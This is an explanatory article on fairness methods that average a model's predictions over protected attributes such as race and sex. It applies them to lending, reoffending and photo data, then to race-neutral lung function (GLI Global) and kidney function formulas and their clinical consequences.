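The bank cannot work out C from its records, because the same records would result if the officers had treated Black applicants fairly and undercharged white applicants by 2 points. With absolute error, C is a median instead of a mean, so if there is little noise, the averaged model predicts the rates that the majority paid. These are the right rates only if the officers treated the majority fairly.

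The theorem also assumes that the whole direct effect is discrimination. Suppose the officers fairly considered job security, which differs between the groups but was not recorded by the bank. The full model would attribute part of job security's effect to race, and averaging would remove a legitimate difference. In simulations with no discrimination but a relevant input missing, averaging did slightly worse than a standard model that used the protected attribute. Grabowicz and colleagues argue that this gives developers a reason to look for the missing inputs.

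### When discrimination changes the weight of an input

Officers can also discriminate by treating the same fact differently. Suppose a fair credit limit equals the applicant's annual income, x, but officers give Black applicants 20% less. With d equal to 1 for Black applicants and 0 for white ones, the recorded limit is

y = x(1 + cd), with c = −0.2

Averaging with population shares gives

a(x) = x(1 + c · E[d])

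If 40% of applicants are Black, everyone gets a limit of 0.92x. At an income of $50,000, a Black applicant's limit rises from $40,000 to $46,000 and a white applicant's falls from $50,000 to $46,000. The error is $4,000 at this income and $8,000 at twice that, so adding a constant cannot correct it. The theorem does not cover this case, and Grabowicz and colleagues say they offer no guarantee beyond additive discrimination.

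With more than one input, this kind of discrimination can also change how applicants rank. Suppose half of the applicants are Black and the fair score is salary plus self-employment income, but officers count only half of Black applicants' self-employment income. The averaged model then counts 75% of everyone's self-employment income.

| Applicant | Salary | Self-employment income | Fair score | Averaged score |
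|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | $40,000 | $50,000 | $90,000 | $77,500 |
| Q | $50,000 | $38,000 | $88,000 | $78,500 |

The fair rule ranks P above Q, but the averaged model reverses that order, even if both are white. Averaging has therefore spread the officers' distortion to people they treated fairly.

A bank that knew its officers had treated white applicants fairly could recover the fair rule in both examples by putting all the weight on white applicants, much like Yang and Dobbie's white-only model. But the bank would need evidence of that fair treatment from outside its lending records.

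Yes-or-no decisions cause a milder problem. Logistic models add effects on the log-odds scale, so discrimination that is additive on that scale is not additive in the probabilities. Suppose officers divide Black applicants' odds of approval by nine, and half of the applicants are Black. Someone with a fair approval probability of 90% gets an averaged probability of 70%, while someone at 99% gets 95%. Averaging still ranks applicants correctly, but no single constant correction restores the fair probabilities.

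### Inputs that discrimination has shaped

Salary may itself reflect discrimination by employers. Suppose it depends on skills, s, but Black workers earn less than equally skilled white workers:

x₁ = s − d

With d again equal to +1 for Black applicants and −1 for white ones, the recorded interest rate becomes β₀ − s + 2d, which is 4 points higher for Black applicants than for equally skilled white ones. Averaging over race removes the officers' discrimination and gives β₀ − x₁, which equals β₀ − s + d. The remaining difference of 2 points comes from the employers' discrimination.

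Grabowicz and colleagues treat the remaining difference as indirect discrimination if the link between race and salary is unfair, which they leave to the law to decide. For example, women applying to graduate school at Berkeley were admitted less often than men, but they had applied to departments with lower admission rates, and the process was judged legal. In contrast, the link between race and literacy was unfair in American states that required voters to be literate while systematically limiting Black people's access to education.

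To correct an input like salary, Grabowicz and colleagues apply averaging twice:

1. Fit a model of salary using skills and race.
2. Average its predictions over race to get a corrected salary. In the example, this is s.
3. Enter the corrected salary into the interest rate model, and average that model over race too.

The result is β₀ − s, so only skills determine the rate. But this nested version gives everyone with the same skills the same corrected salary. Suppose the salary model predicts $36,000 for a Black applicant and $40,000 for an equally skilled white one, and the groups are the same size. A Black applicant with those skills who actually earns $41,000 then has their salary lowered to $38,000.

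A counterfactual version avoids this by keeping the part of the salary that the model could not predict:

1. Subtract the prediction for the applicant's own race from the actual salary, which leaves $5,000.
2. Average the predicted salary over race, which gives $38,000.
3. Add the two together, which gives $43,000.

This is more accurate, but the bank has to know each applicant's race, which is also a drawback of the subtraction method that Yang and Dobbie considered for bail decisions. A white applicant who also earned $41,000 would get a corrected salary of $39,000. The unexplained $5,000 may also include discrimination that varies from person to person.

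Grabowicz and colleagues compare the counterfactual version with a 2019 method by the computer scientist Silvia Chiappa, which sets everyone's protected attribute to one reference value instead of averaging over all values. Grabowicz and colleagues prove that their version is at least as accurate in linear models, but there the two methods' predictions differ only by a constant, so the ranking of applicants is the same. They measure accuracy against the recorded decisions, so a smaller error does not necessarily mean fairer predictions.

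Both the nested and the counterfactual versions require the developer to know which inputs discrimination has shaped and what else determines those inputs. If the bank has no data on skills, for example, it cannot estimate how much less employers pay equally skilled Black workers. The bank must also know the direction of cause and effect. Suppose its records contain a credit score measured after the loan, which is affected by both the interest rate and race. A full model that includes this score can show a direct effect of race even if the officers ignored race.

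Grabowicz and colleagues suggest that a bank could instead get a corrected salary from the applicant's employer, which can calculate it more easily. But the employer would have to tell the bank how much it underpays its staff. They also warn that a company could correct only the final decision, leave the inputs uncorrected, and still describe its system as fair.

Software can learn some causal relationships from data. However, *Fairness under Graph Uncertainty* (2026) reports that learning the full diagram requires restrictive assumptions, and that fairness guarantees can fail if those assumptions are wrong. The paper's method groups the variables into clusters and learns only how the clusters are related. Several sets of clusters could be the right ones to adjust for, so the method trains the model to limit unfairness in the worst case among them. This requires less causal knowledge than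 correcting each input, but it is a different method from averaging.

### Tests on simulated decisions

To test a method against fair decisions, researchers need to know what those decisions would have been, which usually means simulating them. Grabowicz and colleagues define a method's resilience as

Ω = (error of a standard model trained on fair decisions) / (error of the method trained on discriminatory decisions)

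Both errors measure the distance from the fair decisions. A resilience of 1 means that discrimination in the training data did no harm. In the original loan example, suppose that random variation in fair rates gives even a perfect model an average squared error of 1. The full model's error would be 2 and the blind model's 1.36, so their resilience would be 0.50 and 0.74, compared with 1 for the averaged model.

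Grabowicz and colleagues generated 1,000 random data sets, each with 10,000 people, two relevant inputs and a protected attribute with two values. When discrimination added a fixed amount to a linear outcome, averaging reached the maximum resilience and did much better than the other methods. For yes-or-no decisions, it did only slightly better than standard models. This fits the theorem, which covers the linear case exactly.

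Another simulation gradually strengthened the correlation between one input and the protected attribute. The averaged model's resilience stayed high, while the blind model's fell as it relied more on that input as a proxy. With neural networks and a more complicated pattern, the averaged model was more resilient than the blind one in about 80% of data sets.

They also tested what each method does when there is no discrimination to correct. In an invented hiring data set, the employer hired people based only on work experience. On average, women had less experience and longer hair. The table shows how close several methods came to the lowest possible error, scored as 1.

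| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Averaging with fitted weights | 1.000 |
| Separate rules, with neither group preferring the other's | 0.997 |
| Equal false negative rates | 0.838 |
| Equal overall error rates | 0.777 |
| Equal false positive rates | 0.570 |
| Equalized odds | 0.328 |
| Equal hiring rates | 0.179 |

Averaging does well here because the full model finds no direct effect of sex, so there is nothing to remove. Methods that equalize hiring rates without using sex have to find substitutes for it, such as long hair, and favoring long hair harms women with short hair. But the comparison assumes the difference in experience is fair. Someone who thinks discrimination caused that difference would not count agreement with the employer's decisions as success.

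The 2022 paper reports a similar side effect. In one simulation without discrimination, the first input had no effect on decisions, while the second affected them and was correlated with the protected attribute. Methods that enforced equal rates began to use the first input as it became more strongly associated with the protected attribute. This let them use the second input more while still meeting the fairness requirement.

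### Tests on reoffending and credit records

Grabowicz and colleagues also tested the optimal mixture on the COMPAS records of 7,214 people in Broward County, Florida, from 2013 and 2014. The models predicted reoffending, and race was the protected attribute. Averaging was among the most accurate methods and left a medium gap between Black and white people's rates of predicted reoffending. A method that forced the rates to be similar left a much smaller gap, but it was far less accurate and widened other gaps.

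On the German Credit data, which covers 1,000 borrowers, averaging over sex gave the highest accuracy and the smallest gap in predicted creditworthiness.

In both data sets, however, the averaged model performed much like the blind one. The result was the same in the New York bail data and in the earlier test of "train then mask" on COMPAS records. Accuracy is also hard to interpret here, because the test labels come from the same records as the training labels. If police caught Black reoffenders more often than white ones, a model that repeated this pattern would score as more accurate.

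In the 2022 paper, Grabowicz and colleagues increased the bias in the COMPAS data by removing 500 Black people who had not reoffended. If they chose these people at random, this multiplied the odds of reoffending by the same factor for all Black people, whatever their other inputs. A logistic model can capture that change entirely in its coefficient for race, so the test suited averaging. Averaging removed the influence of race and preserved the influence of age and prior offenses, the two inputs most correlated with race. Most competing methods produced smaller gaps between the groups, but they did so by using race directly or by changing the influence of at least one of those two inputs, and they were often much less accurate.

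The strongest test on real data was to recognize blond hair in photographs of celebrities, where the fair label was known. Grabowicz and colleagues relabeled half of the blond men in the training set as not blond and left the test labels correct. They drew colored boxes on each training photo to mark the person's sex. To score a new photo, they ran the neural network once with each sex's marking and averaged the results.

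The averaged model came close to a network trained on correct labels, both in its errors and in the gaps between men and women. The blind network did badly, especially on blond men, because it used features such as face shape to infer sex. A method that equalized error rates produced the smallest gaps on two of three measures but the largest errors.

This discrimination affected only blond men, so it was not additive and the theorem does not explain the result. The likely reason is that the averaged prediction stayed above the 50% cut-off. For a photo of a blond person, an ideal full model would predict about 50% with the male marking and 100% with the female one, which average to 75%. More discrimination could push the average below the cut-off. If 80% of the weight were on men and 70% of blond men had the wrong label, the average would be 44%, and the model would classify both blond men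 and blond women as not blond.

Averaging also required the network to respond to the markings instead of the faces, even though no training photo showed a man with a female marking. Widening the boxes reduced the errors, up to a width of about 10 pixels. In a bank's records, race could be just as hard to separate from the other inputs, and a developer would have no correct labels to check whether the separation had worked.

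### Averaging over several attributes

A developer can average over race and sex together by making one prediction for each combination:

a(x) = Σ f(x, d₁, d₂) · P∗(d₁, d₂), summed over all combinations of race and sex

The full model has to allow race and sex to interact. Suppose loan officers overcharge only Black women, by 2 points. A model with one term for race and another for sex cannot represent this, because it has to split the surcharge between Black people and women. It could then attribute the rest of the surcharge to other inputs that help to identify Black women, and averaging would not remove that part. If the model includes the interaction and 10% of applicants are Black women, averaging adds 0.2 points to what everyone is charged.

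Grabowicz and colleagues used the COMPAS data to compare Black men, the most disadvantaged group, with the other combinations of race and sex. Averaging produced smaller gaps in predicted reoffending and in false positives (people wrongly predicted to reoffend) than the standard full model did. It also produced smaller gaps than GerryFair, a method designed to protect overlapping groups, and remained accurate. However, the gap in how often predictions of reoffending were correct was slightly larger with averaging than with the standard model.

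Each extra attribute multiplies the number of groups. Race and sex with two values each make four groups, and adding five age bands makes 20. Some groups will contain few people, so the full model has less data for each prediction and may extrapolate more often.

### Where biased labels do the most damage

These tests date from 2021 to 2023. A later study did not test averaging, but it helps to explain why averaging changed so little on the COMPAS data. In *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies*, Ceccon, Cornacchia and colleagues (2025) changed some of the disadvantaged group's favorable labels to unfavorable ones, trained blind models on the altered data and tested them on unchanged labels.

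The table shows the gap between groups in the share of actual positive cases that the model identified. The second column shows how well the other inputs predict group membership, from 0.5 (no better than guessing) to 1 (certainty).

| Data | How well inputs reveal the group | Gap, original labels | Gap, 20% changed | Gap, all changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Census income, by sex | 0.93 | 8 points | 21 points | 55 points |
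| Chest X-rays, by sex | 1.00 | 1 point | 9 points | 48 points |
| COMPAS, by race | 0.69 | 17 points | 21 points | 15 points |
| Employment, by race | 0.68 | 5 points | 5 points | 9 points |

In the COMPAS data, the other inputs are weak proxies for race, so a blind model cannot limit the effect of the false labels to Black people. It identifies fewer true positives in both groups, much as averaging spreads discrimination across everyone. With census records or X-rays, the blind model can infer group membership from the other inputs, so it mainly harms the disadvantaged group.

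Averaging can therefore help most where the inputs reveal the group, but the groups' inputs overlap too little there, as they did for the restaurants. In the X-ray data, predicting how a woman's X-ray would be labeled if she were a man would be almost pure extrapolation.

Changing the training data is an alternative. Ceccon and colleagues found that when 20% of favorable labels were changed, leaving the disadvantaged group out of training narrowed the gap in six of eight comparisons, although most of the changes were small relative to the variation between runs. This gives some support to using the white-only model when labels are discriminatory. *Fair Bayesian Data Selection via Generalized Discrepancy Measures* (2025) proposes a less drastic approach that selects individual training examples, and tests it on images of faces with two levels of label bias.

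## Lung function tests: one reference formula for all race groups

Lung function testing now routinely uses a method closely related to averaging. Many laboratories used to interpret breathing tests with formulas that predicted smaller lung volumes for Black patients. In 2023, the American Thoracic Society, a professional society for lung specialists, recommended a single formula for everyone, fitted so that four race groups count equally. The data used to fit it have a problem similar to the one with the loan officers' decisions, because the lung volumes of apparently healthy people may already reflect unfair conditions such as polluted air or dangerous work.

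### How a lung test uses a prediction

In a spirometry test, the patient takes a deep breath and blows it out as hard as possible into a machine. The machine records the volume of air from the first second, called FEV₁, and from the whole breath, called forced vital capacity or FVC. Tall people have larger lungs than short people, so doctors compare each result with the volume that a reference formula predicts for a healthy person of the same age, sex and height:

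Percent of predicted = 100 × measured volume / predicted volume

Doctors also check whether the result is below the lower limit of normal, which is set so that 5% of healthy people fall below it. A higher prediction therefore gives the patient a worse score for the same measurement. In the bail and insurance examples, by contrast, the prediction itself was the score or the price.

In 2012, the Global Lung Function Initiative (GLI), an international group of researchers, published formulas with a term for each race group. The Global Lungs Initiative's *Implementing GLI 2012 lung function regression equations* (2015) gives their form:

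Predicted FEV₁ = exp(a₀ + a₁ · ln(height) + a₂ · ln(age) + race term + age curve)

The table shows the formula's results for a 53-year-old man who is 175 cm tall. The "other" row is for people who are of mixed descent or don't belong to any of the four groups.

| Group | Race term, men | Predicted FEV₁ |
|---|---|---|
| White | 0 | 3.70 litres |
| Northeast Asian | −0.0351 | 3.58 litres |
| Southeast Asian | −0.0881 | 3.39 litres |
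| Black | −0.1589 | 3.16 litres |
| Other | −0.0708 | 3.45 litres |

Because the race term is inside an exponential, it multiplies the prediction. A Black man's predicted volume is 15% lower than a white man's at every age and height. If both blow 3.16 litres, the Black man reaches 100% of his predicted volume and the white man 85% of his.

### Refitting without race is not quite averaging

In *A Race-neutral Approach to the Interpretation of Lung Function Measurements*, Bowerman, Bhakta and colleagues (2023) used the 2012 data on 74,185 people to produce new equations called GLI Global. According to *Anomalous Differences Between the Global Lung Function Initiative 2023 and 2012 Spirometry*, the data cover 57,394 people of European descent, 8,255 Southeast Asians, 4,991 Northeast Asians and 3,545 people of African descent. The researchers weighted each person by the inverse of their group's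 share of the data, so one person of African descent counts about 16 times as much as one person of European descent.

The developers of GLI Global then fitted a new formula to the weighted data, with only age, sex and height as inputs (Moffett, Bowerman and colleagues, 2023, *Global, Race-Neutral Reference Equations and Pulmonary Function Test Interpretation*). GLI Global is therefore a blind model, fitted to an artificial population in which the groups are the same size. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* instead describes it as a weighted average of the race-specific equations, which would make it an averaged model.

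The averaged model is the older "other" equation, which Moffett and colleagues say came from averaging the four race-specific equations. The coefficients are consistent with this, since the "other" term is −0.0708 for both sexes and the mean of the four race terms is −0.0705 for men and −0.0710 for women.

Equal weights make each group a quarter of the artificial population, but the groups' shares still vary with height. Suppose that healthy lungs hold 3 litres in short people and 4 in tall people, minus 0.5 for anyone in group A. In group A 30% of people are tall, and in group B 70% are. Averaging the two groups' predictions with equal weights gives 2.75 litres for short people and 3.75 for tall people. A formula refitted without group, even with both groups weighted equally, predicts 2.65 and 3.85, which overstates the effect of height by a fifth because a tall person is more likely to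 come from group B.

This proxy effect is possible in the real data. The GLI weights depend on group and sex but not on age or height, and *Anomalous Differences* reports that the mix of groups still varies considerably with age after weighting. For example, the data include no Northeast Asian children under 10, so Northeast Asians make up more than a quarter of the weighted data at older ages.

The height coefficients have also changed. For men's FEV₁, a₁ rose from 2.22 in the 2012 formula to 2.46 in GLI Global, as implemented in the software function *getLMS_GLIgl*. The 2012 formula predicts an FEV₁ 46% higher for a man of 190 cm than for a man of 160 cm of the same age and race, and GLI Global predicts one 53% higher. When researchers tested GLI Global on an Iraqi population, taller people had lower scores than shorter people, as they would if the formula overstated the effect of height.

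Another possible explanation, besides a proxy effect, is that height matters more in some groups than in others. The 2012 formula has one height coefficient for all groups, which would have been estimated mostly from white people's data. The developers could fit a separate height coefficient for each race, which would help to distinguish between the two explanations, and then average the coefficients.

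For most people, the choice between refitting and averaging makes little difference. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (Adibi and Sadatsafavi, 2026) compared the old and new equations among 9,878 American adults. For people in the survey's "other race" category, GLI Global moved the prediction 12.5% of the way from its old value to the white value. If the old value came from the "other" equation, the predicted volume changed by just under 1%.

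### One patient and several thresholds

Suppose the 53-year-old man in the table is Black and blows 2.38 litres. The 2012 formula puts him at 75% of predicted, just above its lower limit of normal for Black men, which is 2.36 litres. The "other" equation, which is close to GLI Global, puts him at 69% and has a lower limit of 2.66 litres. The result that counted as normal is now abnormal, and the consequences depend on who is using it:

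- His doctor is more likely to order further tests, which could find a disease early.
- If he is a veteran with a lung condition from his service, his disability rating rises from 10% to 30%, worth about $4,110 more a year at 2023 rates.
- If he wants to be a firefighter, he fails a standard that disqualifies anyone below 70%.
- If he has lung cancer, a surgeon may be less willing to operate. Surgeons who used race-neutral results were less likely to recommend removing part of a Black patient's lung. This could deny him a cure or spare him a dangerous operation.

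If he has chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), its severity grade stays the same, because grade 2 covers everything from 50% to 79%.

A low score helps someone seeking treatment or compensation but hurts someone who has to prove fitness. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that a 1978 American workplace rule on cotton dust required a race adjustment so that employers would not turn away Black applicants, but the same adjustment could hide disease in a clinic.

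In 2024, researchers projected the national size of these effects by applying both sets of equations to a US health survey and scaling the results up to the population. The table gives the net change after a switch to GLI Global.

| Outcome | Black people | White people |
|---|---|---|
| Low lung volume without airway obstruction | +2.34 million | −5.37 million |
| Moderate or severe COPD | +428,000 | −1.10 million |
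| Moderate or severe impairment rating | +638,000 | −938,000 |
| Disqualified from firefighting | +754,000 | −1.27 million |
| Veterans' disability pay per year | +$1.10 billion | −$0.52 billion |

Findings of low volume without obstruction rise by 141% among Black people. They fall by 69% among white people and by 1.37 million among Hispanic people, most of whom the 2012 equations treated as white. Diagnoses of obstruction change less, because doctors base them on the ratio of FEV₁ to FVC, and the race terms lower both volumes by similar proportions.

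About 216,000 Black veterans would receive more money, with 37% of them getting $1,991 more a year and 3% getting $27,600 more. About 150,000 white veterans would each lose at most $4,110 a year. The firefighting figures include everyone exposed to dust or fumes at work, most of whom will never apply to be firefighters.

Moffett and colleagues found a similar pattern in the records of 8,431 patients at one medical center. With GLI Global, the share of Black patients with restricted lungs rose from 26.8% to 37.5%, and the share of white patients fell from 22.6% to 18.0%. But GLI Global removes race from only part of the diagnosis. A diagnosis of restriction also requires a low total lung capacity, and doctors still judge every patient's capacity with a reference formula derived only from white people.

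Mass General Brigham's hospitals and the University of California, San Francisco have switched to GLI Global, according to the hospital system's *Efforts underway to end race based lung function assessments*, which also describes a 2025 proposal to compensate people whose disability payments were too low because of the old equations. The Veterans Health Administration has switched too. In *Reply to*, List, Au and colleagues (2024) answer staff at one of its hospitals who objected to the process.

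The cut-offs can change along with the formula. In *Author Reply*, Cooper and Stanojevic (2026) call for lung specialists to re-evaluate decisions that depend on thresholds. A fire department could lower its limit from 70% to 64% to keep the man in the example eligible, and his doctor could still treat 69% as a warning. The lower limit would also admit more white applicants, so the department would need evidence that people who score 64% can do the work safely.

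### Do the new scores predict symptoms and death?

The usual measure of accuracy is the chance that a randomly chosen person who had an outcome, such as death, scored lower on the lung test than a randomly chosen person who did not. Guessing gives 0.5. In the 2024 projections' data on 369,077 people, the difference in this measure between the old and new equations ranged from −0.008 to 0.011 across symptoms, hospital stays, new disease and death.

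Accuracy can stay similar while millions of diagnoses change, because the accuracy measure averages over every possible cut-off. With the cut-off at the lower limit of normal, GLI Global flagged more Black people who went on to have the outcome, for most of the outcomes studied, but it also flagged more who did not. It flagged fewer white people in both groups.

Adibi and Sadatsafavi show that the test is also weak evidence that a formula is right. They added a deliberately absurd formula that predicts the same FEV₁ for everyone, whatever their age, sex or height. Among people with a smoking history, respiratory symptoms or lung disease, it predicted death within ten years far better than either real one:

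| Formula | Accuracy for death within ten years |
|---|---|
| GLI 2012, by race | 0.604 |
| GLI Global | 0.640 |
| Same prediction for everyone | 0.787 |

Age is a likely reason. Older people have smaller lung volumes and die sooner, so a score that ignores age predicts death well, even though a doctor can learn little from it about the patient's lungs. Leaving out race could improve a score's predictions of death in the same way if Black patients die earlier for reasons unrelated to their lungs.

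Other studies test whether the same score means the same risk for everyone. Adibi and Sadatsafavi review several. In 2012, Burney and Hooper found that Black and white people with the same FVC in litres had the same risk of death. Later work found that race-averaged scores predicted long-term survival better than race-specific ones, and that race-specific equations did not improve predictions of breathlessness. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* cites similar results for complications after surgery. Among children with the same FEV₁ score, asthma diagnoses and emergency visits differed less across race groups when the scores came from GLI Global.

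These results favor GLI Global for medical care, where the same score should indicate the same risk for every patient. The New York bail data showed the opposite pattern, with averaging making the same score mean different risks. The results differ because the patient's own lung measurement provides the information about risk here, and a race-specific formula removes part of that information.

The 2012 equations gave healthy Black and white people the same average score because each group had its own standard. GLI Global introduces a gap, with Black people scoring lower on average. Adibi and Sadatsafavi note that no score can generally satisfy both aims, and that equal averages may matter more for jobs and insurance than for treatment.

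### What equal weights assume

Whether GLI Global sets the right standard depends on why lung volumes differ. The reference data come from people who did not smoke and reported no respiratory symptoms, but some may have had unnoticed lung damage. The right prediction for Black patients is the white prediction if harmful exposures caused the whole difference between Black and white people, and the 2012 prediction for Black patients if exposures caused none of it.

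Adibi and Sadatsafavi calculate which answer GLI Global implies:

Implied share = (GLI Global − old Black prediction) / (old white prediction − old Black prediction)

Using the new equations for Black adults in the US survey amounts to assuming that exposures caused 62% of the gap, a share the developers never estimated. An earlier study by the same team attributed 26% of the gap to social conditions. The true share could be higher, because such estimates can include only the conditions that a survey records.

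The next table shows the result of each assumption for the man who blew 2.38 litres. The GLI Global row uses the 62% average.

| Standard | Predicted FEV₁ | His score |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 formula for Black men | 3.16 litres | 75% |
| Exposures explain 26% of the gap | 3.30 litres | 72% |
| Average with equal weights ("other") | 3.45 litres | 69% |
| GLI Global | 3.50 litres | 68% |
| Average weighted by group sizes in the data | 3.63 litres | 65% |
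| 2012 formula for white men | 3.70 litres | 64% |

He qualifies as a firefighter if exposures explain 26% of the gap, but not under GLI Global. The table also shows that equal weighting makes a Black patient look healthier than weighting groups by their numbers in the data would, because it counts Black people more heavily and so lowers the standard.

The argument for equal weights is that 77% of the people in the data are of European descent because of which laboratories contributed, and there is no medical reason to base a worldwide standard on that mix. The argument against them is that the four groups are just as arbitrary as the mix. Adibi and Sadatsafavi point out that the African group comes entirely from the United States, that investigators at some sites gave every participant the same racial label, and that no evidence supports giving each group a quarter of the weight. They report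 that the developers consider the effect of the weights minimal. But under the 2012 coefficients, this man's prediction differs by 5% between equal weights and weights proportional to group size, which suggests the effect is not minimal for him.

*Race-Specific Spirometry Equations Do Not Improve Models of Dyspnea* objects that weighting by race still assumes that healthy lungs differ by race. It proposes instead a formula that ignores race at every stage, and finds that this may work equally well for adults over 35. But such a formula still weights each group, by its share of the sample, and it allows the same proxy effects.

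GLI Global lowers predicted volumes for white patients by about 6%, so their lungs look healthier than before. Even if exposures explain exactly 62% of the gap, that doesn't justify lowering the predictions for white patients. If exposures explain all of it, the white formula was right for everyone, and the new one could miss early disease in white patients. Averaging has spread the effect of the exposures over everyone, as it spread the loan officers' surcharge over all borrowers.

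Patients and doctors disagree about the change. In a survey of 994 adults in 43 countries that Adibi and Sadatsafavi helped run, 40% preferred the race-specific lung equations and 28% the averaged ones. In another survey of 66 American lung specialists, 9% recommended race-specific equations and 64% preferred averaged ones.

### The kidney formula

Kidney tests allow a more direct check because researchers can measure the true value. Doctors judge kidney function by the glomerular filtration rate (GFR), the amount of fluid the kidneys filter each minute, adjusted for body size. Laboratories usually estimate GFR from the blood level of creatinine, a waste product. In earlier studies, Black participants had higher creatinine levels on average than others with the same GFR, so the standard American formula multiplied the estimate by 1.159 for Black patients.

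In 2021, researchers tested two ways to remove race from the formula for estimated GFR. One kept the old formula but dropped the multiplier for Black patients, which puts all the weight on the estimate for non-Black patients. The other refitted the formula without race, and kidney organizations recommended this version. For a 60-year-old man with a creatinine level of 1.5 mg per deciliter, the old formula gives an estimated GFR of 57 if he is Black and 50 if he is not. The refitted formula gives 53 in either case.

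The researchers compared the formulas' estimates with the measured GFR of 4,050 people, 14% of them Black. The table shows the median errors. A plus sign means the formula made the kidneys look healthier than they were.

| Formula | Black patients | Other patients |
|---|---|---|
| Creatinine, with race | +3.7 | +0.5 |
| Creatinine, multiplier dropped | −7.1 | +0.5 |
| Creatinine, refitted without race | −3.6 | +3.9 |
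| Creatinine and cystatin C, refitted without race | −0.1 | +2.9 |

Refitting halved the error that dropping the multiplier caused for Black patients, but it created an opposite error for everyone else. The gap between the groups' errors is 7.6 with either method. Varying the share of Black people in the training data from 0 to 100% moved the error from one group to the other without changing the gap, as changing the mixing weights does in an additive model.

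The refit may also contain a small negative proxy effect, because patients with high creatinine are slightly more likely to be Black. A formula without race should therefore depend less on creatinine. For men with low levels, the exponent on creatinine did move closer to zero, from −0.411 to −0.302, although the uncertainty ranges overlap.

As with lungs, the errors help some patients and harm others. The refitted formula raises the estimated share of Black adults with chronic kidney disease from 14.3% to 16.3%, about 620,000 more people, and lowers the share of other adults from 11.7% to 10.3%, about 3.2 million fewer. Black patients may get treatment sooner but lose access to drugs that are unsafe for weak kidneys. Other patients may get those drugs when they are dangerous, or learn of the disease too late.

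Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, reduced the gap between the groups' errors from 7.6 to 3.0, more than any choice of weights did, because race explains less once both markers are known. Bowerman and colleagues sought a similar improvement in lung tests by adding sitting height, in case body proportions accounted for the differences in lung volume. Among 6,984 Americans, sitting height made the predictions slightly more precise but did not explain the differences between race groups.
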